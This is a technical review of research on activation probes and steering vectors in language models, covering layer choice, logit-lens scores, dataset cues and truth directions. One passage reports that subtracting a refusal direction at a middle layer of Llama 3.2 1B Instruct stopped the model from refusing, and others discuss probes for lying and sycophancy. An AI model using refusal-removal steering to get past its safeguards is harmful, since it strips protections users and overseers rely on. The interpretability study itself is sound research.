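Billa's logistic-regression probe exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer from L0 to L25 in all five families, yet steering at early layers did nothing. Billa attributes the accuracy to the 2,304-dimensional space, which has room for a boundary between almost any two groups. That would explain high accuracy on the training examples, but Billa cross-validated the probe, so its accuracy was measured on examples it had not seen. Unequal classes may be a better explanation. Billa implies, but doesn't state, that the probe separated the same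 two groups that define the steering vector. If it did, the sequence family had 10 examples of "November" and 423 others, so always guessing "other" would be right 98% of the time. The same guess would be right 90% of the time for geography and 88% for arithmetic. Accuracy above 93% would then be weak evidence that early layers represent the concept at all.

The layer selected using the probe gave 87% of the best available effect for arithmetic and 40% for geography, but only 1% for sequences.

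The logit-lens score had one clear failure, on geography, where it peaked at L25, the last layer. Steering there produced 0.1% of the effect it had at L22. The failure disappears if L25 is excluded, as Billa does in one of two comparisons because the score behaves oddly at the last layer. After that layer, the logit lens performs the same calculation as the model, so the score should equal the model's accuracy. For geography the score was 28.0%, while the model answered 60.1% of the prompts correctly. Billa suggests that Gemma's last layer has a different representation, but that could not cause a mismatch if the lens received the activation the model uses. A measurement error, such as normalising the last activation twice, seems more likely.

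Billa argues that the logit-lens score predicts steering because the output step is roughly linear, so the effect of adding $v$ depends on which tokens $v$ favours when multiplied by the output matrix. This is the formula for $\Delta$ with the later layers left out. The results for odd and even numbers fit this explanation. The score reached 0.265 there, but the steering vector ranked the token "odd" more than 13,000 places down the vocabulary, and steering raised its probability by less than 0.01. Across concepts, though, this direct check on the steering vector predicted the effect less well (correlations of 0.73 to 0.84 in three models) than the logit-lens score did (0.86 to 0.90). If alignment with the output fully explained the effect, the direct check should have predicted it better. The logit-lens score also reflects whether the model knows the answer. It was between 0.47 and 0.95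 on prompts that Gemma answered correctly and between 0.00 and 0.17 on the rest.

Billa also used the score to predict which concepts can be steered, by comparing each concept's highest score with its largest steering effect. Across about two dozen concepts with two possible answers each, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts with a score near zero, which can hardly be steered. Among concepts scoring above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, but stayed at 0.84 or higher in the other three models.

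The method requires one correct token per prompt, and behaviours such as sycophancy or honesty don't have one. Billa proposes extensions to longer answers but doesn't test them systematically. The only behavioural test was on refusal in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, where Billa ranked layers by how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts. This ordinary readability score had a correlation of 0.945 with the steering effect across the eight layers tested. Subtracting the direction changed nothing at L0, where the direction separated 65% of the prompts correctly, but it stopped the model from refusing at L13, where the direction separated all of them.

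### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

A layer can also score well when a probe reads the concept from it because the probe uses a different direction from the steering vector. Suppose an activation is $(c + n,\; n)$, where $c$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the concept and $n$ is unrelated noise. The difference-of-means steering vector points along the first coordinate. The best probe uses the direction $(1, -1)$, which subtracts the second coordinate from the first, cancelling the noise and recovering $c$ exactly. Steering along $(1, -1)$ would also change the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the concept.

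Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

$\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary within each class, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the class means, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a probe that cancels noise, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker compared all the directions at the same side effect, so that none would score better just by disturbing the model more. They defined the side effect as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences.

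The experiments tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. In all six combinations of concept and model, the direction that classified examples best was closer to the noise-cancelling end than the direction that steered best. For truthfulness, the best classifying direction had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, these two directions steered about equally well, and a direction between them beat the difference of means by 27% to 56%. That advantage vanished in two models and shrank in the third when the probe and the steering test used the same texts, so it is weak evidence about sentiment itself.

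Probe accuracy measures how well a layer separates examples along the probe's direction, but researchers often steer along a different one, such as the difference of means. At the main layer tested, the best probe scored an example with the concept higher than one without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference of means. A separation index computed along the steering vector avoids this particular mismatch.

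### Later layers can undo the change

Let $\delta_l$ be the difference between the steered and unsteered activations after layer $l$. The next layer passes this difference on and adds its own reaction to it:

$$\delta_{l+1} = \delta_l + F_{l+1}(h_l + \delta_l) - F_{l+1}(h_l).$$

If the reaction is close to $-\delta_l$, little of the change survives. Several layers can also remove it bit by bit.

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, added vectors to the activations of speech recognisers, which have a stack of layers similar to a language model's, and tracked the effect through later layers. They wanted to reduce transcription errors for groups of speakers with high error rates by pushing those speakers' activations towards those of a group with fewer errors. In one run with Wav2Vec2, they added a vector pointing from male to female speakers near the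 fourth of 24 layers. Immediately afterwards, a probe classified 99.87% of the male speakers' clips as female, up from 8.09% without steering. By the last layer, the figures were 40.56% with steering and 39.67% without, so a probe could barely detect the change. The word error rate rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%.

This looks like downstream repair, but the last-layer probe misclassified nearly 40% of the male clips even without steering, so it may have been too inaccurate to detect a change that was still there.

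Probes can show how far a steering vector persists through the layers, but its effect has to be measured in the output. With a similar vector in Whisper, the probe at the last encoder layer classified 96.53% of male clips as female, compared with 5.13% without steering, yet the word error rate improved by only 0.24 percentage points. Repair cannot explain the small improvement, because the vector was still detectable at the last encoder layer. The decoder, which writes the transcript, probably makes little use of the direction, which is again the problem of output alignment.

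Repair may not explain why steering early layers failed in Gemma either. Billa also added small random vectors at each layer and measured how far they moved the final logits. At layers where random vectors had a large effect, steering tended to have almost none, with a pooled correlation of $-0.706$. The network was evidently not absorbing every early disturbance. Early steering vectors may have changed many logits without favouring the chosen answer. However, Billa did not run this test with the steering vectors themselves. The test also measured the effect per unit of vector length, and activations tend to be shorter in early layers, so a vector of a given length disturbs them more.

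### When the next token is already settled

If token $b$ leads token $a$ by a margin $m$ in the logits, steering makes $a$ the top choice only if it raises $a$'s logit relative to $b$'s by more than $m$. If the margin widens in late layers, a vector that could have made $a$ the top choice earlier may be too weak.

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) use this idea to explain why probes and steering work best at different layers. They studied emotion in three models that accept text, audio and images. They trained a probe to recognise five emotions from one kind of input, then tested it on another. For steering, they added an emotion vector, scaled to 12% of the length of the activation it was added to, while the model wrote up to 80 tokens. A separate classifier estimated the probability that the text expressed the emotion.

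| Model | Layers | Probe-best layer | Steer-best layer | Gap | Correlation across layers | Joy effect when steering four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 28 | L27 | L20 | 7 | 0.45 | +0.549 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | L25 | L15 | 10 | 0.55 | +0.415 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36 | L10 | L19 | 9 | 0.36 | +0.022 |

The layers where steering works best lie between 48% and 74% of the way through the network, while the layers where probes are most accurate range from 29% to the end. Wang and colleagues conclude that choosing a layer by probe accuracy is a mistake and recommend the middle-to-late range instead.

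The headline figure, that steering in the right place is about 26 times stronger, comes from comparing an effect of +0.549 in Qwen when steering L10, L14, L18 and L22 together with +0.021 when steering L27 alone. Four injections disturb the model more than one, whatever layers they are at, so the ratio partly reflects the number of layers steered. When only one layer was steered at a time, the effect was +0.152 at L18 and +0.021 at L27, a sevenfold ratio. But this comparison used only 30 prompts, and the 95% interval for L18 (−0.004 to +0.313) includes zero and overlaps the interval for L27. A larger sweep, with 20 prompts and five random seeds per setting, gives better evidence that position matters. The effect for joy peaked at L18 with +0.194, and the effects for all three emotions tested were close to zero in the last three layers.

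The correlations in the table also complicate the conclusion, because layers with higher probe accuracy tended to steer better. Before the experiment, Wang and colleagues decided to count either of two results as evidence of a mismatch: a correlation below 0.30 between probe accuracy and steering effect across layers, or peaks at least five layers apart. All three models met only the second criterion, so the evidence of a mismatch is the distance between the peaks.

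Comparing curves by their peak layers is unreliable when a curve is nearly flat. In Qwen, the probe had already reached 95% of its peak accuracy at L20, the best layer for steering. A researcher who chose the earliest layer within 5% of the probe's peak accuracy would have picked the right layer. The best layer for steering also moves from L18 to L20 when the steering strength rises from 0.08 to 0.12.

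Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer of Qwen to find where its choice of token is determined. The median rank of the target emotion's name was about 10,000 through L22, then jumped to first or second at L23. For this analysis, they place the steering peak at L19, where the model represents the emotion but hasn't yet converted it into a choice of word. They argue that the choice is fixed by L27.

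The timing is consistent with the model having already decided, but it doesn't establish that as the cause. L27 is Qwen's last layer, so no later layer can convert the vector into a form that affects the output. A badly aligned vector would therefore fail there even if the model were still undecided. Comparing $\Delta$ with the margin $m$ at each late layer would distinguish the two explanations, but Wang and colleagues don't report either quantity. They ran the timing analysis only on Qwen.

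They also tried to turn the account into a formula, in which the effect depends on probe accuracy above a threshold $\theta$, multiplied by the number of remaining layers beyond another threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{effect}(l) \propto \max(0,\ \text{probe}(l) - \theta)\times\max(0,\ L_{\max} - l - \tau).$$

With both thresholds fitted separately to each model, the formula correctly predicted a peak at L20 in Qwen and was one layer off in Phi-4, predicting L16. In MiniCPM it still missed by nine layers, predicting L10 instead of L19. Two adjustable numbers per model make it easy to match a single peak, so the results in Qwen and Phi-4 are weak evidence for the formula.

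MiniCPM also weakens the larger claim that models share a range of good layers for steering. Steering four of its layers produced an effect of +0.022, with an interval from −0.064 to +0.122. Because steering joy had no detectable effect in MiniCPM, even at several layers in the recommended range, the model provides little evidence about which layer is best. Without MiniCPM, the evidence for a shared range comes from two models whose best layers for steering are at 48% and 74% of their depth.

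### Why the studies favour different depths

Billa found that steering Gemma worked best at layers 22 to 24 of 26, just where the right answer begins to appear in the logit lens. Wang and colleagues found that steering works at layers before the emotion word appears in the logit lens and weakens at later layers. The studies differ in several ways, any of which could explain the different results.

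The most obvious difference is the task. Billa wanted one particular next token, such as "9". A vector built from late activations on prompts where the model is about to produce "9" can raise that token's probability directly, with little further processing by later layers. No single token makes a paragraph joyful. Wang and colleagues built their vectors by averaging activations over all the tokens of a text, so at a late layer the vector may blend many next-word predictions, few of which fit the next word in the new text.

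Scaling could also matter. Billa added the raw difference of means, whose length varies between layers, while Wang and colleagues set the vector's length to a fixed fraction of the activation's. If the raw difference grows with depth, Billa's method steers more strongly in late layers. The readability scores also differ, because one requires the correct token to rank first and the other requires a probe trained on sounds or images to work on text.

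Sadeghi and Becker ran the closest thing to a common test. They steered both truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in the same three models, using the difference of means scaled to a fixed share of the activation's length. For truthfulness, they measured the log-probability of a complete true answer minus that of the best false one. For sentiment, they measured the log-odds of positive against negative words as the next token after "Overall, the experience was". These are some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC is the chance that an example with the concept gets a higher probe score than one without it.

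| Layer (of 32) | Truthfulness, AUROC | Truthfulness, steering effect | Sentiment, AUROC | Sentiment, steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| L10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| L14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| L20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| L28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

Probes worked best at L14 for both concepts, but steering worked best at L10 for truthfulness and L28 for sentiment. The two steering effects have different units, so only comparisons within a column make sense. At L28, a probe could still read truthfulness almost as well as at any other layer, but steering truthfulness there had almost no effect. Truthfulness steering also faded in the late layers of Qwen and Gemma. Sentiment steering kept growing up to the last depth tested in Qwen, but in Gemma it fell to a little under 60% of its peak.

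This resembles the disagreement between Billa and Wang et al. Steering late layers worked well when measured on the next word and badly when measured on a longer answer. The resemblance supports an explanation based on the task but doesn't prove it, because the concept and the way of measuring it changed together. The side effect also varied between layers in this sweep, so a larger effect at one layer may partly reflect more disruptive steering.

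In the same results, steering at the probe-best layer in each of the six combinations gives between 68% and 94% of the largest effect at any of the ten depths. That is a real loss, but far smaller than the near-total failure at L27 in Qwen2.5-Omni. One difference is that Sadeghi and Becker's probe-best layers were all near the middle of the network, so much of the computation was still to come.

None of these studies steered both single-token facts and free-text emotion in the same model, with the same scaling, while recording the logit-lens score and probe accuracy at every layer. Scoring truthfulness by a one-word answer, or sentiment by a written paragraph, would also help separate the effect of the concept from the effect of how it is measured.

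### How far readability helps in other settings

In speech models, how well probe accuracy predicts the best layer to steer varies from case to case. Bourrel and colleagues correlated each layer's probe accuracy with the largest improvement from steering that layer at any strength. For age in HuBERT, the rank correlation was 0.643, and the probe-best layer (13) was next to the steer-best one (12). For sex in Whisper, the correlation was 0.004, and the two layers were 9 and 23. Both cases used the difference of means on the same collection of recordings, so the method of building the vector doesn't explain the contrast. However, the improvements were tiny, so noise could easily have affected the ranking of layers. Of the 22 settings that Bourrel and colleagues reran after a wide search, none reduced the error rate by as much as 0.7 percentage points.

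A probe can also learn to predict the model's behaviour instead of a label supplied by the researcher. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, asked a language model after each sentence of a story how happy, sad or frightening it was. Linear probes on layer 9 activations predicted these ratings well, even though the activations came from the story without the question. This is closer to what a steering researcher wants, because the probe predicts something the model later expresses. The result is still a correlation, and Bigelow and colleagues ran separate steering experiments to test whether the representations affected the ratings.

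Researchers met a similar problem earlier in knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. A popular approach first uses causal tracing to find the layers responsible for a fact. The researcher adds noise to the subject of the sentence (say, "Lionel Messi"), which disrupts the correct answer, then restores the original activations at one place and checks how much of the answer's probability returns. This gives stronger evidence than a probe because it intervenes on the model. But Peter Hase and colleagues warned in 2023 that the place where tracing locates a fact need not be the best place to edit it. Restoring a missing signal is a different operation from installing a new one, and a layer that is good for one can be mediocre for the other.

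Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied the same question in models that fill in masked tokens over several rounds. They compared two of these models with two conventional left-to-right models of the same size and depth. In all four, causal tracing pointed to the MLPs of the early-to-middle layers at the last token of the subject. Park and Jo then edited 500 facts at a time at different layers of the diffusion models. Edits worked at many layers, and worked best in an early-to-middle range that overlapped the traced region without matching it exactly. They used tracing to find the approximate region, then chose the layers to edit by measuring how well the edits worked.

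## Why a direction found in one dataset can mean something else in another

Poor output alignment can make steering fail even on the dataset used to compute the vector. On a different dataset, steering can also fail if the direction no longer tracks the concept. A difference of means captures the concept along with other differences between the two groups of examples. Some of those differences are accidents of how the dataset was built, and some layers represent these accidents more strongly than the concept.

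### Dataset cues

A dataset cue is a property that varies with a concept in one dataset but isn't part of the concept. Suppose the harmful requests in a refusal dataset mostly mention weapons, while the harmless ones mostly mention cooking. The "harmfulness" direction then points partly from cooking to weapons. In an honesty dataset, wording is a cue if the honest replies are longer or more hesitant than the dishonest ones. The answer letter can also be a cue unless the researcher randomises it, as Tan and colleagues do.

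*Probing the Probes* (2025) calls a feature spuriously correlated with a concept if it helps predict the concept but isn't causally necessary for it. In its experiments, directions from classifier probes often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on such features. The classes were already the same size, so balancing them does not remove the problem.

In the extreme case, the cue and the label agree in every training example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls this perfect aliasing. No probe can then distinguish the two using the labels alone, however many examples it is trained on.

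A probe can also pick up a useless direction by chance. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that least-squares probes trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) put most of their weight on directions along which the activations barely vary and whose correlation with the target is no larger than sampling error would produce. These correlations disappear in a fresh sample of prompts, but a dataset cue is present in every new sample from the same source, so a held-out test split from that dataset cannot reveal it.

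### A worked example with two layers

Suppose that a layer represents the concept along one axis with weight $a$ and a dataset cue along a perpendicular axis with weight $b$. The label $y$ and the cue $z$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, both labels are equally common, and each axis has independent noise with a spread of 1:

$$h = (a\,y + \varepsilon_1,\; b\,z + \varepsilon_2).$$

In dataset A, the cue always equals the label ($z = y$). The class means are $(a, b)$ and $(-a, -b)$, so the difference of means points along $(a, b)$. Dividing by the length $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$ gives the unit direction

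$$u = \frac{(a,\,b)}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}.$$

Projecting an example from A onto $u$ gives $m_A\,y$ plus noise with a spread of 1, where

$$m_A = \frac{a\cdot a + b\cdot b}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}} = \sqrt{a^2+b^2}.$$

In dataset B, the cue is reversed ($z = -y$). If the researcher keeps the direction from A, the cue now counts against the concept:

$$m_B = \frac{a\cdot a - b\cdot b}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}} = \frac{a^2-b^2}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}.$$

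The class means are $2m$ apart, so $d' = 2m$, and the earlier correlation formula becomes $r = m/\sqrt{m^2+1}$. An early layer might represent the cue strongly ($a = 1$, $b = 3$) and a middle layer the concept more strongly ($a = 2$, $b = 1$).

| | Early layer | Middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| $m_A$ | 3.16 | 2.24 |
| $r$ on A | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| $m_B$, direction from A | −2.53 | 1.34 |
| $r$ on B, direction from A | −0.93 | 0.80 |
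| $r$ on B, direction rebuilt from B | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| $r$ on an equal mix of A and B, direction built from the mix | 0.71 | 0.89 |

A researcher who ranks layers on dataset A picks the early layer. On dataset B, the early layer's direction misclassifies almost every example, while the middle layer still classifies about 91% correctly. Changing the type of probe wouldn't help, because the noise is the same on both axes and the best linear probe on A already uses the direction $(a, b)$.

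Rebuilding the direction on B hides the failure. The new direction is $(a, -b)$, and the early layer again scores 0.95, so the researcher again prefers it, even though the two datasets' directions at that layer are nearly opposite. The problem shows only when the same direction is tested on both datasets, so *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends scoring a fixed direction across conditions and reporting the results beside those of the refitted directions.

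Mixing the datasets equally helps because the cue then agrees with the label only half the time. The cue cancels out of the difference of means, leaving the concept axis, and the middle layer scores highest. The mix doesn't have to be equal. If the cue contradicts the label in one example in ten, the early layer's score falls to 0.80, while the middle layer's is 0.90. A few counterexamples can correct the ranking if the researcher has thought of the cue and included them.

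### Truth and negation

Truthfulness is the most thoroughly tested case. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The simplest of their nine tasks uses statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of which are false. A second task uses negated versions, such as the true statement "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

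Probes trained on the affirmative statements were almost perfect on held-out affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On the negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

Accuracy on affirmative statements can't be used to detect this change, because it is equally high before and after it. Choosing the earliest layer within 5% of peak accuracy would have found the best steering layer for Qwen2.5-Omni. Here, the same rule would select a layer around L4, where the direction reverses under negation.

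The worked example explains the reversal. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. Following earlier work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, Poulis and colleagues describe truth with two directions. One, $t_G$, separates true from false in the same way for all statements. The other, $t_P$, does so for affirmative statements and in reverse for negated ones. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

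$$\tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P.$$

For affirmative statements, truth lies along $t_G + t_P$. For negated ones, it lies along $t_G - t_P$. A probe trained on the former and applied to the latter gets a signal proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2,$$

which is the $a^2 - b^2$ of the example. The probe reverses wherever $t_P$ is stronger. At L7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 10%. At L12 they explained about 33% each, and by L16 $t_G$ was ahead, so the measured strengths fit the pattern of reversal and recovery.

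The early probes are more likely to detect whether the city and the country belong together than whether the statement is negated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that these probes mainly capture negation, which they call sentence polarity, but that can't be quite right because none of the training statements was negated. A matching city and country make an affirmative statement true and a negated one false. Early layers could represent the match between "Paris" and "France" before the model has combined it with the word "not".

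Bürger and colleagues studied only layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which covers fourteen models, still starts from that result. In Llama 3.1 8B, though, the two directions are about equally strong around layer 12. Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transitional stage in the computation rather than how models represent truth in general.

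### Harder statements and different prompts

The best layer also depends on the task, even when the researcher builds a new direction for each task. Facts about one or two cities became readable in early to middle layers, while arithmetic such as "37 + 15 = 52" and statements about how many of five cities are in a given country became readable much later. A layer that works well for facts would therefore be a poor choice for arithmetic. At L12, for example, a probe trained and tested on one-step arithmetic had an AUROC of only about 0.65.

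Poulis and colleagues also computed a common layer score for each task. It divides the squared distance between the class means and the overall mean by the variance within the classes, averaged over all coordinates. The score is related to $d'$ but doesn't need a direction. It peaked at different layers for different tasks.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found a smaller shift with probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy peaked two layers deeper, at layer 16, when the test statements contained logical forms such as "and" and "or". In Gemma 2 9B, a probe designed to account for polarity levelled off from layer 21, while ordinary logistic regression fluctuated from layer to layer.

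At L25 of Llama 3.1 8B, some directions transferred widely and others hardly at all:

- The probe trained on single affirmative facts worked well on negated facts, pairs of facts joined by "and", and counts over two cities. It did badly on counts over five or six.
- The probe trained on one-step arithmetic reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks, but dropped sharply on two-step arithmetic and further on three-step arithmetic.
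- A probe trained on counts over two cities scored 0.57 on counts over five, where a probe trained on that task scored 0.82.

The last result matters because truth was readable in the harder task, but the old direction missed it. Accuracy within a task dropped when the list grew from two cities to three, perhaps because the model can check two cities without counting. But harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out length as a cause.

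The text around a statement can also change the truth direction. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a factual statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those found without the prompt. Probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy at some layers under this prompt. The request to judge correctness cannot explain the whole change, because keeping the question but leaving out "Answer:" gave directions close to the original ones. Replacing the question with a nonsense sentence and keeping "Answer:" also changed the directions considerably. One plausible reason is that the model is about to reply after "Answer:", so the last token also carries information about the model's next word.

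Chat formatting is a similar cue. Researchers often train truth probes on plain statements and apply them to conversations, where special markers separate the user's turns from the model's. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a truth probe trained without these markers can perform poorly in chat settings. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that the loss in performance depends on the layer. In Llama, a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on the formatted text at L24 to L30 but worked at deeper layers, so the main experiments used L56. At the layers where the probe transferred, the formatting shifted all the scores up or down without changing the direction.

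### Whether there is a general direction for truth

Researchers disagree about whether these failures happen because a model has one general direction for truth that narrow datasets fail to isolate, or because it represents truth differently in each domain.

The doubts go back to early tests of probes trained on a single benchmark. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on TruthfulQA, the benchmark Li and colleagues used to choose attention heads, and tested them in Llama 2 7B Chat on eight other datasets covering factual questions, summaries and sentence completion. They then trained new probes on 41 datasets from other tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where 50 is chance.

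| Method | TruthfulQA only, tested on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA only, tested on eight others | 41 datasets, tested on the same eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.3 | 54.4 | 69.2 |
| Difference of means | 77.1 | 50.7 | 70.5 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 79.5 | 56.5 | 77.7 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 63.0 | 63.3 | 64.8 |

Fine-tuning also failed to transfer, so the problem isn't limited to linear probes. The training data did not separate truth from whatever else distinguishes right from wrong answers in TruthfulQA.

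Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. We would expect this from the worked example, where a few examples from B weaken the cue but more examples from A never do.

The probes combined attention heads from many layers, so the improvement doesn't identify a single layer whose truth direction works across datasets. The probes also used a fixed cut-off, classifying an answer as true whenever its projection was above zero. If every activation in a new dataset shifts the same way, accuracy can fall to 50% even though true answers still score higher than false ones. Part of the drop from 77.1% to 50.7% may therefore come from the cut-off rather than the direction. AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on how the answers rank.

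Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, rather than whether a given statement was true. Their seven tasks included general knowledge, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred among the three general-knowledge tasks (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) but otherwise mostly failed to transfer. A probe trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. Neither weighted combinations of the six separate probes nor a more complex nonlinear probe closed the gap.

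They attribute the failures to the angles between the probes. In the main experiment, at the last layer of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which they describe as near-orthogonal. That is a loose threshold, because two random directions in the model's 3,584-dimensional space would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. They also found that probes restricted to a few coordinates used almost entirely different ones for different tasks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when several coordinates carry the same information, which of them such a probe uses can be almost arbitrary.

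Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that whether a truth direction keeps its meaning across datasets depends on the model, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but worked on four in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in that model's instruction-tuned version.

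However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, and they tested each model at only one layer, chosen with the variance score. For Llama 3.1 8B this was L12, where Poulis and colleagues found $t_G$ and $t_P$ equally strong. The formula above predicts a signal near zero there, so small differences between topics could determine which ones score above 0.5. Some of what Bao and colleagues attribute to the model may therefore come from the choice of layer, and separating the two would require testing every layer in every model.

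Other results from Bao and colleagues give more support to the idea that one direction works across datasets. Probes trained on simple statements in Llama 3.1 8B also worked on MMLU and TriviaQA questions. On MMLU, these probes generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. When they replaced the model's weights with random ones, AUROC on one topic fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes depended on something the model had learned.

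Successful transfer could still come from a cue that both datasets share. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this for earlier truth probes by training a classifier on short word sequences, with no access to the model. When the training data was statements that one number is larger or smaller than another and the test data was Spanish–English translations, the classifier scored 0.49 and the published probes scored 0.97. When the training data was city statements and their negations and the test data was negated translations, the classifier scored 0.50 and the published probes scored 0.96 and 0.99. Surface wording doesn't explain these transfers, but other cues might. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* acknowledges that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

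### What training on every domain can show

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the two sides by proposing that a model has many truth directions: some general, some specific to one domain, and many shared by only a few. They tested Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They chose layer 33 based on how well probes transferred between these types, rather than on accuracy within one of them.

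Probes trained on any of the five ordinary types worked on the others but failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first, sycophantic lying, the model changes its answer to match a user's stated belief. In the second, the prompt asks for statements from a dishonest person, and Ying and colleagues count true statements as lies because true statements violate the request. A probe trained on this second dataset did worse than chance on the five ordinary types, with an AUROC of about 0.28. The reversed labels probably account for at least part of this, because any signal for literal truth that the probe learned would have the opposite sign on the ordinary types.

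Training on all the domains together recovered strong performance on every one, so one direction can classify examples from all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that general truth directions exist even where transfer between pairs of domains fails, but a direction that works across all the domains need not be a single feature of the model.

A direction can look general even when the tasks share no direction for correctness. Suppose a model represented correctness along seven perpendicular directions, one per task, each with a $d'$ of 10 and equal noise in every direction. The normalized sum of the seven unit vectors would have a $d'$ of $10/\sqrt{7} \approx 3.8$ on every task, which corresponds to an AUROC above 0.99 if the scores are normally distributed.

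Azizian and colleagues found something similar. A single probe trained on all seven of their tasks worked about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes, and both did only slightly worse than the task-specific probes. Their results conflict less with those of Ying and colleagues than the titles suggest, because in both studies one direction could cover every domain in the training data. Evidence for shared directions has to come from domains outside the training data, as it does in the transfer among the five types of truth and the 70% that Liu and colleagues reached on new tasks.

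Ying and colleagues also found that ordinary cosine similarity can miss shared information. Two probes can have a cosine near zero and still transfer almost perfectly (definitional to empirical truth reached 0.99), because most of the 8,192 dimensions barely vary and mainly add noise to the comparison. They weight the dimensions by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations instead:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

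This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The 98% is less surprising given that the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. One probe was trained on the test domain and is nearly always right there, so its scores almost match the labels, and the other probe's correlation with those scores is close to a direct measurement of its transfer. The result is good evidence against judging directions by their ordinary cosine, as Azizian and colleagues did, but the measure can't predict transfer to a dataset without labels.

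Training can also change how well a direction transfers between domains. Probes trained on four of the truth types detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models. After chat training, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. A direction that transfers in a base model may therefore need retesting in the chat version.

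### What the truth probes imply for steering

Nearly all this evidence is about reading a model's activations rather than changing them. Poulis et al., Liu et al., Azizian et al. and Bao et al. tested whether probes classify activations correctly, but none used the directions to steer a model.

A direction can give reversed readings on a dataset and still steer the model in the intended direction there. In the worked example, adding the early layer's vector moves the concept coordinate in the intended direction on both A and B, but it moves the cue coordinate more. The early layer's unit vector has a component of only 0.32 along the concept axis, compared with 0.89 for the middle layer's. At the same length, the early vector therefore moves the concept about a third as far as the middle vector does, and the cue about twice as far. The effect of that larger shift in the cue depends on whether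 later layers use it.

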